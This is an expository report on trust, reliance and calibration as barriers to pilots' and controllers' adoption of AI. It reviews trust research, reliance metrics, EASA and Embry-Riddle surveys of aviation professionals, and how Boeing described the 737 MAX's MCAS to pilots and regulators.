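# Trust and communication as barriers to operator adoption of AI in aviation

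## Trust, reliance and calibration in cockpits and control rooms

Airliners and air traffic control centres have used automation for decades. In a modern cockpit, the autopilot holds heading and altitude while a flight management system handles navigation and performance. This automation has cut pilots' workload, but Bender and colleagues (2025) warn that it can also make pilots complacent and erode their manual flying skills. Artificial intelligence is newer. Research teams have built prototypes that suggest a diversion airport in bad weather, forecast how busy a sector of airspace will become, or help controllers sequence arriving aircraft. Some intended users reject such systems even where they would help, while others follow automated advice they should have questioned. Both problems depend on how people come to trust a machine and whether that trust matches how well the machine has performed.

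Several groups influence whether aviation adopts AI. Pilots fly the aircraft and are responsible for its safety. Air traffic controllers in airport towers and radar rooms keep aircraft apart. Traffic managers plan hours ahead for a whole region, slowing or rerouting flights when weather or congestion cuts capacity. Airlines choose equipment, write procedures and train crews. Regulators, chiefly the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), approve equipment and set the rules for using it. The FAA also runs most American air traffic control, so it both buys equipment and regulates aviation.

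In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, "operator" means the person at the controls, but in aviation law it usually means the airline. An "operator" who turns down an AI tool could therefore be a captain ignoring a recommendation or a company declining to buy the product, and the reasons will rarely be the same. Here, "front-line operator" means the person and "airline" means the company.

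### Rules, learned models and agents

A fixed rule-based system, such as the TCAS collision-avoidance equipment on airliners, does what its programmers specified. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and, when its rules predict a dangerous encounter, commands one crew to climb and the other to descend. Engineers can trace each command to the logic that produced it. Its commands are calculated for pilots who obey quickly and precisely. Pilots do not always do this, so the effectiveness of even this conventional automation depends on how well the crew responds.

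A machine-learned decision aid gets its behaviour from data and leaves the decision to a person. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a prototype that helps a crew choose a new destination when weather or a closure rules out the planned one. It compares runway length with aircraft category and fuel with distance, and also takes passengers' connections into account. The crew can discuss the options with it but stay in charge.

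An AI agent goes further and acts towards a goal on its own initiative. The same paper's example is a digital assistant for remote towers, where controllers run an airport from another location. The assistant takes over repetitive tasks and can carry out certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. The controller's job shifts towards watching for abnormal events, such as an aircraft that fails to leave the runway.

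EASA classifies AI systems by how much they do on their own. Level 1 systems support the human, from machine-learning analysis (1A) to a cognitive assistant (1B). A 2A system completes tasks when the human asks, while a 2B system can take the initiative and negotiate. At level 3 the AI runs the operation, either with a human who can step in (3A) or without one (3B). The EUROCONTROL paper argues that AI departs from familiar cockpit automation at 2B. It also notes that no amount of theoretical training will let a pilot follow how a complex learned system reached its answer unless designers add some explanation. Without one, the pilot must come to trust the system on other grounds or will reject its advice.

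Most of the classic research on trust predates these AI systems and concerns conventional automation. Its account of human attitudes and behaviour probably still applies fairly well. The biggest difference is how much of the machine a user can hope to understand.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

The usual definition of trust comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as engaging the autopilot, following a suggested heading or leaving a reading unchecked.

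Lee and See use a model from social psychology to connect trust and reliance. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they do not, as when a pilot trusts the automation but has no time to set it up. Self-confidence also matters. People who rate their own skill highly and the machine poorly tend to stay in manual control, while people with the opposite view tend to hand over control. In one comparison that Lee and See cite, students were more self-confident than pilots and less willing to give tasks to the automation, apparently because the pilots knew it better.

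"Acceptance" can mean either a general willingness to work with a system or agreement with one piece of its advice. A controller may welcome a conflict-resolution tool and still reject a particular solution, for instance because they would have solved the problem differently (researchers call the degree of match "strategic conformance"). Adoption means that an organisation or a profession has put a system into regular use. An airline can adopt a system that its pilots neither trust nor accept, and the pilots may still have to rely on it.

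### What trust rests on

According to Lee and See, people judge automation from information about its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works, including whether its methods suit the situation and whether the user can understand them. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are now using it for that. For the diversion aid, a log of past recommendations would give pilots information about performance, and an explanation of how it trades fuel against runway length would give them information about process. A pilot who wondered whether the airline wanted safer diversions or fewer missed connections would be asking about purpose.

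People also infer how a system works from what it does, or how well it will perform from what it is for. Trust based on several kinds of evidence holds up better than trust based on one, and trust suffers when the evidence conflicts. Drawing on research into organisations, Lee and See add that efforts to demonstrate reliability may fail if they ignore people's concerns about values and motives. For example, a manager who cites accuracy statistics does not address a worry about the system's purpose.

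Trust does not rise and fall in proportion to reliability. A system's worst behaviour affects trust more than its typical behaviour does. Early failures reduce trust, and later improvement does not fully restore it, in part because people stop using a system they distrust and so never see it get better. A small fault with unpredictable effects can reduce trust more than a large constant one. People will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, since they can work around it.

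Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. The idea goes back to Muir (1987), who wrote that a supervisor "must learn to calibrate his trust" to the machine's trustworthiness (quoted in Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022, *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*). Lee and See call trust above the system's capability overtrust, and trust below it distrust. They use resolution to mean how finely trust separates different levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust.

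Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and situations. A pilot with high functional specificity judges each mode and function separately instead of holding one opinion of "the automation". High temporal specificity means that trust follows changes from moment to moment and from one situation to the next. In practice, this overlaps with resolution. A controller who trusts an aid equally in clear skies and in thunderstorms, even though it performs much worse in thunderstorms, has low temporal specificity and low resolution.

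Training and information about a tool's limits can help with some of this. Lee and See cite work by Masalonis in which training made controllers' trust in decision aids more appropriate when the aids' reliability varied with the situation. In another study, pilots used a display that predicted aircraft movements. Those who knew it was imperfect calibrated their trust better and divided their attention sensibly between the prediction and the raw data.

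### Use, misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley had already distinguished between the use, misuse and disuse of automation. Use is voluntarily switching it on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. In Lee and See's terms, overtrust can lead to misuse and distrust to disuse.

Even careful people can misuse automation. In experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost all of its failures. They were worse at detecting failures when they also had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable. The experimenters suspected that inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent faults explained the result, but they found the same thing with highly experienced pilots and with rare faults. A related failure is automation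 bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other evidence. Cancro and colleagues give a fatal military example, in which a Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force jet after the battery's operators trusted its targeting.

Disuse commonly starts with false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. When the condition almost never occurs, even a small chance of a false alert on each ordinary flight adds up to far more false alerts than true ones. Crews then reasonably learn that the alarm is usually false.

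They also describe "abuse" of automation, in which designers automate functions, and managers install the result, without proper regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is left with whatever work is not automated. Abuse can produce both misuse and disuse, so a pilot's bad habit with a system may have begun with a designer's or manager's decision.

### Counting the errors

Whether reliance is appropriate depends on whether the advice was right, so researchers need to count the two kinds of mistake separately:

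**Over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice**

**Under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice**

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) draws the same distinction between following good outputs and declining bad ones. A person must do both, and a single acceptance rate cannot show whether they do.

Published figures use different denominators, so the same behaviour can produce very different scores. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses essentially these fractions but counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, lists formulas that divide by all initial disagreements, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong.

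A person can also reach the right answer without judging the advice. Someone who already held the correct view and sees the AI agree is counted as accepting right advice, but has shown no skill in telling good advice from bad. Ten of the 22 experiments therefore use stricter measures: how often people switched when they began wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. Both require recording a first answer before the advice appears, which suits a laboratory better than a cockpit. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they are weak evidence about people with thousands of flying hours.

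*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) measured pilots' over-reliance on a decision aid. In one diversion scenario, heavy traffic made Hanover a bad choice, but the aid did not take traffic into account. The researchers counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic. Some pilots avoided Hanover for other reasons, without noticing the traffic problem. A score based only on outcomes would have recorded this as good judgement.

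### A worked example

In this invented example, a controller makes 100 decisions with help from an aid, 80 in ordinary conditions and 20 in storms. The aid is right 95% of the time in ordinary conditions and 60% of the time in storms. The controller alone is right 85% of the time in both. For each decision, the controller can accept the aid's answer or reject it and decide alone.

| What the controller does | Right in ordinary conditions (of 80) | Right in storms (of 20) | Total right | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
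|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 76 | 12 | 88 | 12 of 12 (100%) | 0 of 88 (0%) |
| Never accepts | 68 | 17 | 85 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| Accepts only in ordinary conditions | 76 | 17 | 93 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 12 of 88 (14%) |

Suppose the controller starts by always rejecting the aid. Trusting it enough to accept it in ordinary conditions raises the number of correct decisions per hundred from 85 to 93, but trusting it in storms too lowers the number to 88. A training campaign that raised acceptance from 80% to 100% would therefore look like a success on any measure of uptake while adding five wrong decisions per hundred. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust" for this reason.

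The average accuracy is also misleading. Across all 100 decisions, the aid is right 88% of the time and the controller 85%. Someone who knew only those two numbers would conclude that the controller should always accept the aid's advice, and would lose the five decisions. If the aid were right 88% of the time in every kind of weather, always accepting its advice would be the better policy. The average also depends on the mix of weather. In a month when half the decisions fell in storms, the same aid would be right only 77.5% of the time, which is worse than the controller.

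The selective policy is still far from perfect. If the human's and the AI's mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right in about 98 of the 100 cases, but getting all 98 right would require knowing each time which one to believe. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) is based on comparisons of this kind, measuring the joint result against the human alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of what both know.

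Real users also lack the table. Cancro and colleagues note that a person who knows a machine was 99% accurate in testing still cannot tell whether the case in front of them is the one in a hundred it gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all. The invented controller can at least see a storm on the radar and use it as a cue. An aid would be much harder to use well if its users could see no pattern in its weak spots, even if its average accuracy were better.

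### Why questionnaires do not measure calibration

The easiest way to study trust is to ask people about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found questionnaire ratings used alongside behavioural measures in most of the experiments it reviewed. A typical item asks for agreement, on a seven-point scale, that a system is dependable. Even a sincere answer doesn't measure calibration, which is a relation between trust and reliability. Judging whether a score of 5 is too high or too low requires comparing it with the system's record, and even then no rule converts a 5 into a percentage. A single score for a whole system also hides resolution, since two controllers could both answer 5 while one accepts everything and the other sensibly ignores the aid in storms.

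Trust scores also do not reliably predict behaviour. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators on a simulation with four simultaneous tasks: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. The aviators could switch on automation for any task, with or without a prompt from the screen. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the four trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators completed a questionnaire on their general readiness to trust automation before the trials, and another on their trust in this system after each trial.

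Aviators who were more trusting on one questionnaire also gave higher scores on the one after the trials, but neither questionnaire predicted how long they kept the automation on. Task type and workload were better predictors. Aviators handed over tracking and resource management more often than the other tasks, and they followed prompts more when they felt busier. They used the automation at similar rates whether it was 70% or 90% reliable.

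That last result looks like poor calibration, but the study is not strong enough evidence to confirm it. Each trial lasted about five minutes, which left little time to notice the difference, and a sample of 17 could easily miss a modest effect. There is broader evidence for the gap between scores and behaviour. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the published correlations and found that, on average, people who trusted automation more were not much more likely to depend on it.

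Trust questionnaires may not all measure the same thing. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared two trust scales and found that they captured different constructs. Behavioural studies may not measure trust as an attitude at all. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers typically test for appropriate trust by varying how trustworthy a system is and recording how much people rely on it, which is also how they test for appropriate reliance. A paper that reports "calibrated trust" may therefore have measured only reliance.

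Questionnaires still show how people feel about a system, which matters to a union vote or a purchasing decision. To measure calibration, a researcher could ask controllers how many of the next ten storm recommendations they expect to be right, ask the same question for ordinary weather, and compare both answers with the log. Whether the controllers act on those expectations has to be measured separately, using a record of which advice was wrong.

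## What European aviation professionals refuse, and why

Questionnaires can show what people object to, though not whether their trust is calibrated. EASA described eight imaginary AI systems to aviation professionals and asked those who objected to explain why. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the answers of 231 people. The report labels its results 2024/2025, but the survey ran for three weeks and closed in January 2024, so these opinions are almost three years old.

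EASA sent the survey to its AI community and advertised it online. It was open to anyone in aviation who worked with AI or expected it to affect their job. About 81% of respondents were men, and 78% had more than ten years' experience. Roughly 80% worked in technical parts of the industry and 17% for national aviation authorities. Three-quarters said they worked directly with AI systems.

People who follow a regulator's AI work and volunteer for an ethics survey are not typical of pilots or controllers. They probably know more about AI, and they may be keener on it or more worried. Berlenga does not break the answers down by occupation, which matters because every scenario put the respondent in a particular job. An engineer might have answered one scenario as a pilot and the next as a controller.

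### Eight imaginary systems

Respondents rated each scenario from 1 to 7 for comfort (feeling relaxed about the situation), trust (believing it safe and reliable) and acceptance (being willing to approve it). An acceptance score of 1 to 3 counted as refusal, 4 as no opinion and 5 to 7 as acceptance. Between 182 and 206 people answered each acceptance question.

| Scenario | Comfort | Trust | Acceptance | Mean of the three | Refused | Accepted |
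|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Terminals:** AI allocates airlines to terminals and gates, with some risk of favouring certain airlines | 5.17 | 4.67 | 4.82 | 4.88 | 24% | 59% |
| **Teaming:** AI controls the traffic in a sector while a human planner coordinates flights in and out | 4.78 | 4.59 | 4.78 | 4.71 | 20% | 58% |
| **Rosters:** AI assigns crews to flights using a model of their private lives | 4.82 | 4.68 | 4.20 | 4.56 | 38% | 45% |
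| **Go-around:** AI abandons an unsafe landing and climbs away unless the pilot overrides it | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.27 | 4.46 | 34% | 50% |
| **Radio calls:** AI flags misunderstandings between pilots and controllers, but misreads some voices more than others | 4.89 | 4.11 | 4.30 | 4.43 | 29% | 45% |
| **Maintenance:** AI inspects an aircraft's structure and a human expert signs it off | 4.63 | 4.19 | 4.28 | 4.36 | 35% | 49% |
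| **Bodily data:** sensors track a lone pilot's brain activity, heart, breathing and eyes | 4.22 | 3.86 | 4.47 | 4.18 | 35% | 52% |
| **Loss of skill:** AI has separated traffic for years, then fails, and a controller must take over | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.65 | 3.62 | 49% | 33% |

The overall mean is 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The midpoint of that scale is 4, though Berlenga takes it to be 3.5, so the result is only slightly favourable, and trust in the bodily-data scenario is slightly below neutral. The 4.4 is the average of the scores for acceptance (4.34), trust (4.28) and comfort (4.58), but EASA (2025) announced it as the professionals' acceptance of AI and called it "cautious optimism".

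The averages also hide disagreement. Comfort with bodily monitoring was spread almost evenly across the scale, with 13% choosing the lowest score and 18% the highest, although Berlenga finds no strongly polarised opinions. An airline introducing such monitoring would face some pilots who didn't mind it at all and others who rejected it entirely.

Of 231 respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one scenario, although EASA's summaries give the figure as two-thirds. Those 171 people made 517 refusals in total, about three each. The other 60 refused nothing, although some of them skipped questions.

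### What people accept most and least

The teaming scenario drew the fewest refusals, even though its AI does much of a controller's job, detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft and talking to pilots in a synthetic voice. The scenario uses EASA's vocabulary of human-AI teaming, which may have made the system sound more like a colleague than a replacement.

The loss-of-skill scenario describes a similar system years later. Controllers practise in a simulator every three months but step in for real only about once a year. Then a cyberattack disables the AI during heavy traffic. Most respondents doubted that they could cope. These results are in tension, because a digital controller that people are happy to work beside could leave them unable to take over from it if it worked well for long enough.

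Respondents answered questions about their comfort with their current skills, their trust in those skills and their readiness to work without the system, so a low score here does not mean that they rejected the AI. It could be an accurate self-assessment, especially from someone who has never controlled traffic. This scenario still accounts for 101 of the 517 refusals, and leaving it out raises the overall mean to 4.5.

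Terminal allocation had the highest scores. Berlenga points out that it has no direct bearing on safety. Respondents were fairly comfortable with it even though the question warned of "potentially biased outcomes". Those who refused it mostly wanted evidence that the system worked, a way for staff to correct it, and protection for airlines against unfair treatment.

Bodily monitoring had the second-lowest mean, but more respondents accepted it than accepted the roster system. Its lowest score was for trust, where respondents were asked whether the pilot's data would stay private. A similar question about the radio scenario also scored low, at 4.11. Scores were higher when the trust question was whether AI could be as safe as a human, at 4.50 for the go-around system and 4.59 for the digital controller. Respondents apparently trusted the hypothetical systems more than they trusted whoever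 would hold the data, which in Lee and See's terms is a doubt about purpose.

The bodily-data scenario also removes the second pilot from the cockpit, so some people may have been refusing single-pilot flying rather than the sensors. The scores cannot separate the two objections.

### The reasons they gave

Anyone who refused a scenario was asked what would change their mind and whether they had other ethical concerns. Berlenga sorted the replies into 2,395 items, about 14 for each of the 171 people. Each item is one mention, so people who wrote longer answers count for more. Because Berlenga also merged the answers to the two questions, "ensuring human oversight" could be a complaint about the scenario or a condition for accepting it.

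In Berlenga's own summary, 30% of the items concern the AI system itself, 28% its effects on people, 11% data and 6% aviation safety. These categories are very broad, and demands for human oversight and for better performance both fall under the first. Regrouping the detailed counts gives a more useful picture:

| Reason or condition | Mentions | Share of all 2,395 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and use of data | 347 | 14.5% |
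| Keeping a human in charge | 246 | 10.3% |
| Skills, practice and training | 181 | 7.6% |
| Performance, operating limits and monitoring | 168 | 7.0% |
| Fairness and discrimination | 165 | 6.9% |
| Responsibility and accountability | 120 | 5.0% |
| Opacity: explanation, transparency and knowledge of the system | 85 | 3.5% |
| Threats to jobs and careers | 65 | 2.7% |

These figures are minimums because, within each category, Berlenga gives counts only for reasons with at least ten mentions. The table covers a little over half of all items. The ranking also depends on which scenarios EASA chose. Two of the eight involve intimate personal data, so privacy was likely to rank high.

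Still, the privacy objections were unusually strong. Asked what would make bodily monitoring acceptable, one person wrote, "Nothing. Would quit job." Another compared it to being photographed naked. Several expected their employer to use the data against them or to cut costs. Pilots' organisations share this worry. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by ECA and IFALPA, puts the data rights of aviation professionals first among its urgent challenges.

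In every scenario, some respondents demanded a human in charge. This demand was most common for the go-around system, which the pilot could already override. Some respondents evidently wanted the pilot to make the decision, not just be able to reverse it. One argued that a pilot may sensibly continue an approach after exceeding a limit if there is enough margin to correct it, so an automatic system would cause unnecessary go-arounds. This respondent was concerned about performance as well as control, and expected the AI to miss things that a pilot would take into account.

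Accountability mattered most in maintenance. In the scenario, a drone scans the aircraft and an AI marks each part of the structure green, amber or red. A human expert then signs that the aircraft is fit to fly. One respondent was willing to certify that the check had taken place, but not that its result was right. Another asked whether they would be charged with neglect if the AI missed metal fatigue and the aircraft crashed.

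Respondents were also asked who should be held accountable if, in the teaming scenario, the digital controller failed and two aircraft came too close, without harm. Of these respondents, 39% chose the organisation providing air traffic control, 27% the authority that approved or oversaw the system, and only 6% the human planner. Yet one person feared that the automation's mistakes "would be made mine". A clear rule about liability might reassure such people more than a better explanation of the algorithm.

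### How much of the distrust is about understanding?

Explainability makes up a surprisingly small share of the written answers. Berlenga gives it its own category in only two scenarios, with 21 items for the go-around system and 39 for maintenance. Requests for transparency about the roster and teaming systems add 25, for a total of 85, or 3.5% of everything respondents wrote. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because another 92 items record mistrust of AI without giving a reason, and some of those respondents may have distrusted AI because they didn't understand it. Counting all 92 would bring the share to about 7%.

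Maintenance is the exception, as explainability accounts for 14% of the items there. People ask specifically how the system calculates its result, what the colours mean and where its limits are. This makes sense for someone who has to sign for a conclusion that a machine reached. The need for an explanation seems to depend on what the person must do with the output.

In the conclusion, Berlenga lists explainability first among the steps needed to improve attitudes, followed by demonstrations and proven experience, but the counts support data protection and human control more strongly. A follow-up chapter, *Ethical Concerns of Aviation Professionals Towards AI-Based Systems* (Berlenga, Chambel and Curral, 2025), lists human oversight, transparency and loss of skill among its main findings on why professionals refuse AI.

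### What would change their minds

The conditions differed a lot between scenarios. For bodily monitoring, the most common was assurance that the data would be used only for a good purpose (57 mentions), followed by data protection (39). Some respondents wanted only doctors to see the data, or wanted it deleted after use. In another 18 mentions, respondents rejected sharing such data at all.

To counter loss of skill, people wanted regular manual work (30 mentions) and recurrent training (20). Several thought simulator sessions every three months were not enough. Suggestions included weekly practice and spending half of working time controlling traffic manually. These remedies would be expensive, because an airspace provider that bought the system to save labour would lose some of the saving.

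Some respondents also wanted experience with a system before accepting it. For maintenance, one proposed a long transition in which people would check the machine's work until it proved at least as accurate as a mechanic. For the digital controller, "gaining experience" was the second most common condition, after human oversight. One respondent wrote, "Healthy scepticism of new technology until it has proved itself is not unreasonable."

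Support for regulation was far stronger than support for any of the systems. EASA asked about regulation in six scenarios, leaving out the go-around and maintenance systems. *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, an EASA presentation by Waller, gives the share who wanted it as 80.5% for terminal allocation, 82.7% for rosters, 87.9% for radio monitoring, 89.2% for loss of skill, 93.1% for bodily data and 98.3% for accountability when teaming with AI. Between 52% and 77% named EASA as the body to oversee it, a result probably helped by the agency having recruited many of these people through its own network. The yes-or-no question about regulating "ethical matters" was also easy to agree to, since it mentioned neither cost nor delay.

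EASA has since proposed rules that would require an ethics assessment of AI systems. Waller lists avoiding unfair bias among the requirements, a concern that respondents often raised. Another requirement is that systems working jointly with humans must not create attachment or encourage addictive behaviour. Neither attachment nor addictive behaviour reached ten mentions in any scenario.

### American surveys and the personal gap

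Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in the United States have asked about trust more directly in several surveys. In *Fostering trust in artificial intelligence in commercial aviation*, Halawi, Miller and Holley (2024) analysed answers from 310 American aviation professionals recruited through SurveyMonkey and social media, mainly LinkedIn. Average trust was 3.96 on a scale where 4 is neutral.

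The safer reading is that the average respondent was neutral. The paper calls the average score significantly below neutral (p < 0.001), which is hard to believe. With 310 people, a gap of 0.04 could be that significant only if nearly everyone had almost the same score, and the paper's charts show wide disagreement.

Respondents with longer service were more likely to reject the idea of AI preventing a mistake without their intervention. Senior managers were more likely than staff in lower positions to believe that AI gives reliable results. If that holds more widely, the people who buy AI systems have more confidence in them than the people who will use them. But the paper does not test whether these differences could be due to chance, and one of its age groups is under 18, which is odd for a survey of professionals.

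The reported gap between approving of AI in general and accepting it for oneself comes from an earlier paper, *The Evolution of AI on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and Halawi, 2023), which published preliminary answers from 42 self-identified pilots. Of these, 69% believed that AI provides reliable results, but only 31% were comfortable relying on it for important decisions and 24% trusted it to make decisions in their best interest.

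That is 29 pilots against 10, a large difference even in a small group. But the questions did not mention the cockpit, and they differed in more than one way. A pilot could consistently believe that a tool is usually right and still refuse to let it decide, whether or not the decision affects them personally. A fair test would ask about the same AI function twice, once for other crews and once for the respondent's own flights.

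In a larger and more specific survey, *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025) questioned 220 pilots online between November 2024 and August 2025. Three-quarters were airline captains or first officers, and the others included flight instructors. For *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance*, Miller, Holley and colleagues (2026) then put similar questions to 102 maintenance staff, about a third of them managers.

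| Answer | Pilots | Maintenance staff |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI to assist with their tasks | 52% | 37% |
| Confident that AI makes accurate, timely decisions | 35% | 21% |
| The same, including the middle answer | 73% | 73% |
| Confident that AI is safe and reliable | 33% | 28% |
| The same, including the middle answer | 71% | 67% |
| Important to understand how AI decides | 79% | 80% |
| Important to be able to override AI and stay informed | 93% | 89% |
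| Would trust an AI's decision as much as a human's | 17% | 23% |

Both papers emphasize the higher confidence figures and conclude that most respondents think AI is accurate and safe but still do not trust it. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from counting the middle answer as confidence. The maintenance survey labels that answer "somewhat confident", while the pilot paper reports it as "neutral". Without the middle answer, only a third of pilots were confident in AI's safety, so their reluctance to let AI make decisions is much less surprising.

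Nearly four in five pilots said that understanding how AI makes decisions was important, but the European respondents hardly mentioned opacity. The surveys asked different questions. It is easy to agree that understanding is important when the question suggests it. EASA asked only respondents who had refused a system, and they had to come up with their own reasons. People may well want to understand AI but refuse it for other reasons.

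Only 37% of the maintenance staff surveyed said they trusted AI to assist them, 15 percentage points fewer than among pilots, although AI already helps airlines monitor engines, inspect structures and predict failures. This gives some reason to doubt that familiarity will bring trust, but the two groups of volunteers may differ in other ways. Miller and colleagues thought that AI's success in maintenance was probably making staff trust it more, but a single survey cannot show whether trust is rising or falling. It also doesn't show how much staff rely on the tools, which airline procedures may require them to use.

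## The Boeing 737 MAX and a system pilots were not told about

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight-control function involved in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, was conventional software, not AI, and followed fixed rules, as TCAS does. Respondents to EASA's survey could judge the systems described to them, but most 737 MAX pilots could not form a view of MCAS because they did not know it existed until after the first crash.

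Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives a detailed account of how Boeing developed and described MCAS, drawing on internal Boeing records and about two dozen interviews. Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its conclusions about motive are more open to dispute than the Boeing emails it quotes.

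### What MCAS did

Boeing built the MAX by fitting larger, more efficient engines to its existing 737 NG. They would have sat too close to the ground in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. In one test manoeuvre, a tight high-speed turn, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken, but FAA rules required the resistance to change smoothly. Boeing added MCAS to correct this.

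MCAS acted on the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail:

1. A vane near the nose measured the angle of attack. The aircraft had one on each side, but MCAS read only one of them, switching sides from flight to flight.
2. If the reading passed a threshold while a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, for up to 10 seconds.
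3. The pilot could stop and reverse this movement with the electric trim switches, which also control the stabiliser.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could start again if the reading was still high.
5. This continued until the crew disabled the electric trim with two cutout switches.

A vane stuck at a high reading could therefore keep triggering MCAS. When Indonesian investigators simulated this, the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

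The bad reading also affected other systems. One pilot's control column shook to warn of a stall, the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, and the autopilot could disconnect or fail to engage. The crew needed more and more force to hold the nose up, and no light or message referred to MCAS.

One alert should have warned crews that the two vanes disagreed. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, fewer than 20% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but did not tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash. In August 2018, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that showed the alert as working.

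### How Boeing described it

The FAA grades the extra training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft from Level A to Level E. Reading is enough for Level A, Level B can be a computer course with a test, and Level E requires a full simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to need no more than Level B for the MAX. In 2011, it promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly both versions interchangeably. The House Committee puts the potential cost at nearly $400 million, which seems to include aircraft Southwest only had an option to buy.

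In May 2013, Boeing employees discussed what to call MCAS. An entry in the company's tracking database read, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The cost would come from changing manuals and training. Minutes circulated in June recorded the concern that emphasising a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to keep the name MCAS internally but describe the function externally as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moved the stabiliser. A colleague authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

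Boeing told the House Committee in 2020 that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators and customers, by name and as a new system. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, and that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim. But describing it as part of Speed Trim left out important differences. Indonesian investigators pointed out that MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than Speed Trim did, and that a crew unaware of MCAS could mistake it for Speed Trim. The US transportation department's inspector general found that FAA engineers had not looked closely at MCAS because Boeing presented it as a change to an existing system and said it would activate only in limited conditions.

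Test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, so Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign of MCAS on 30 March 2016. MCAS could now activate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6.

About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He called the system "completely transparent to the flight crew" and said it operated far outside normal flight. By "transparent" he apparently meant that pilots would not notice it, which is almost the opposite of what trust researchers mean by the word. The FAA official who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

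The FAA provisionally chose Level B training that August, and the computer course took about two hours. A more candid description of MCAS might not have changed that decision by itself. In 2015, the FAA had expected several other new systems on the MAX to require simulator training, but it eventually required no simulator training for them.

In July 2014, Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation with two slides about MCAS, but the information did not reach the airline's MAX pilots. The slides also described the weaker version of MCAS.

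### What pilots learned after the first crash

Boeing and the FAA released information in stages:

| Date | What Boeing or the FAA did | What pilots could learn about MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2016 | The FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual | Nothing |
| January 2017 | Boeing asked the FAA to remove it from the list of differences from the 737 NG | Nothing |
| 6 November 2018 | Boeing sent out a bulletin eight days after the Lion Air crash | The symptoms, the repeated nose-down movement and the cutout switches, but not the name |
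| 7 November 2018 | The FAA issued an emergency directive | Much the same |
| 10 November 2018 | Boeing sent a message to airlines | The name, the trigger and the size, speed and repetition of the movements |
| January 2019 | Boeing proposed Level A training on MCAS | Written material only |
| January 2020 | Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots | Practice in a simulator |

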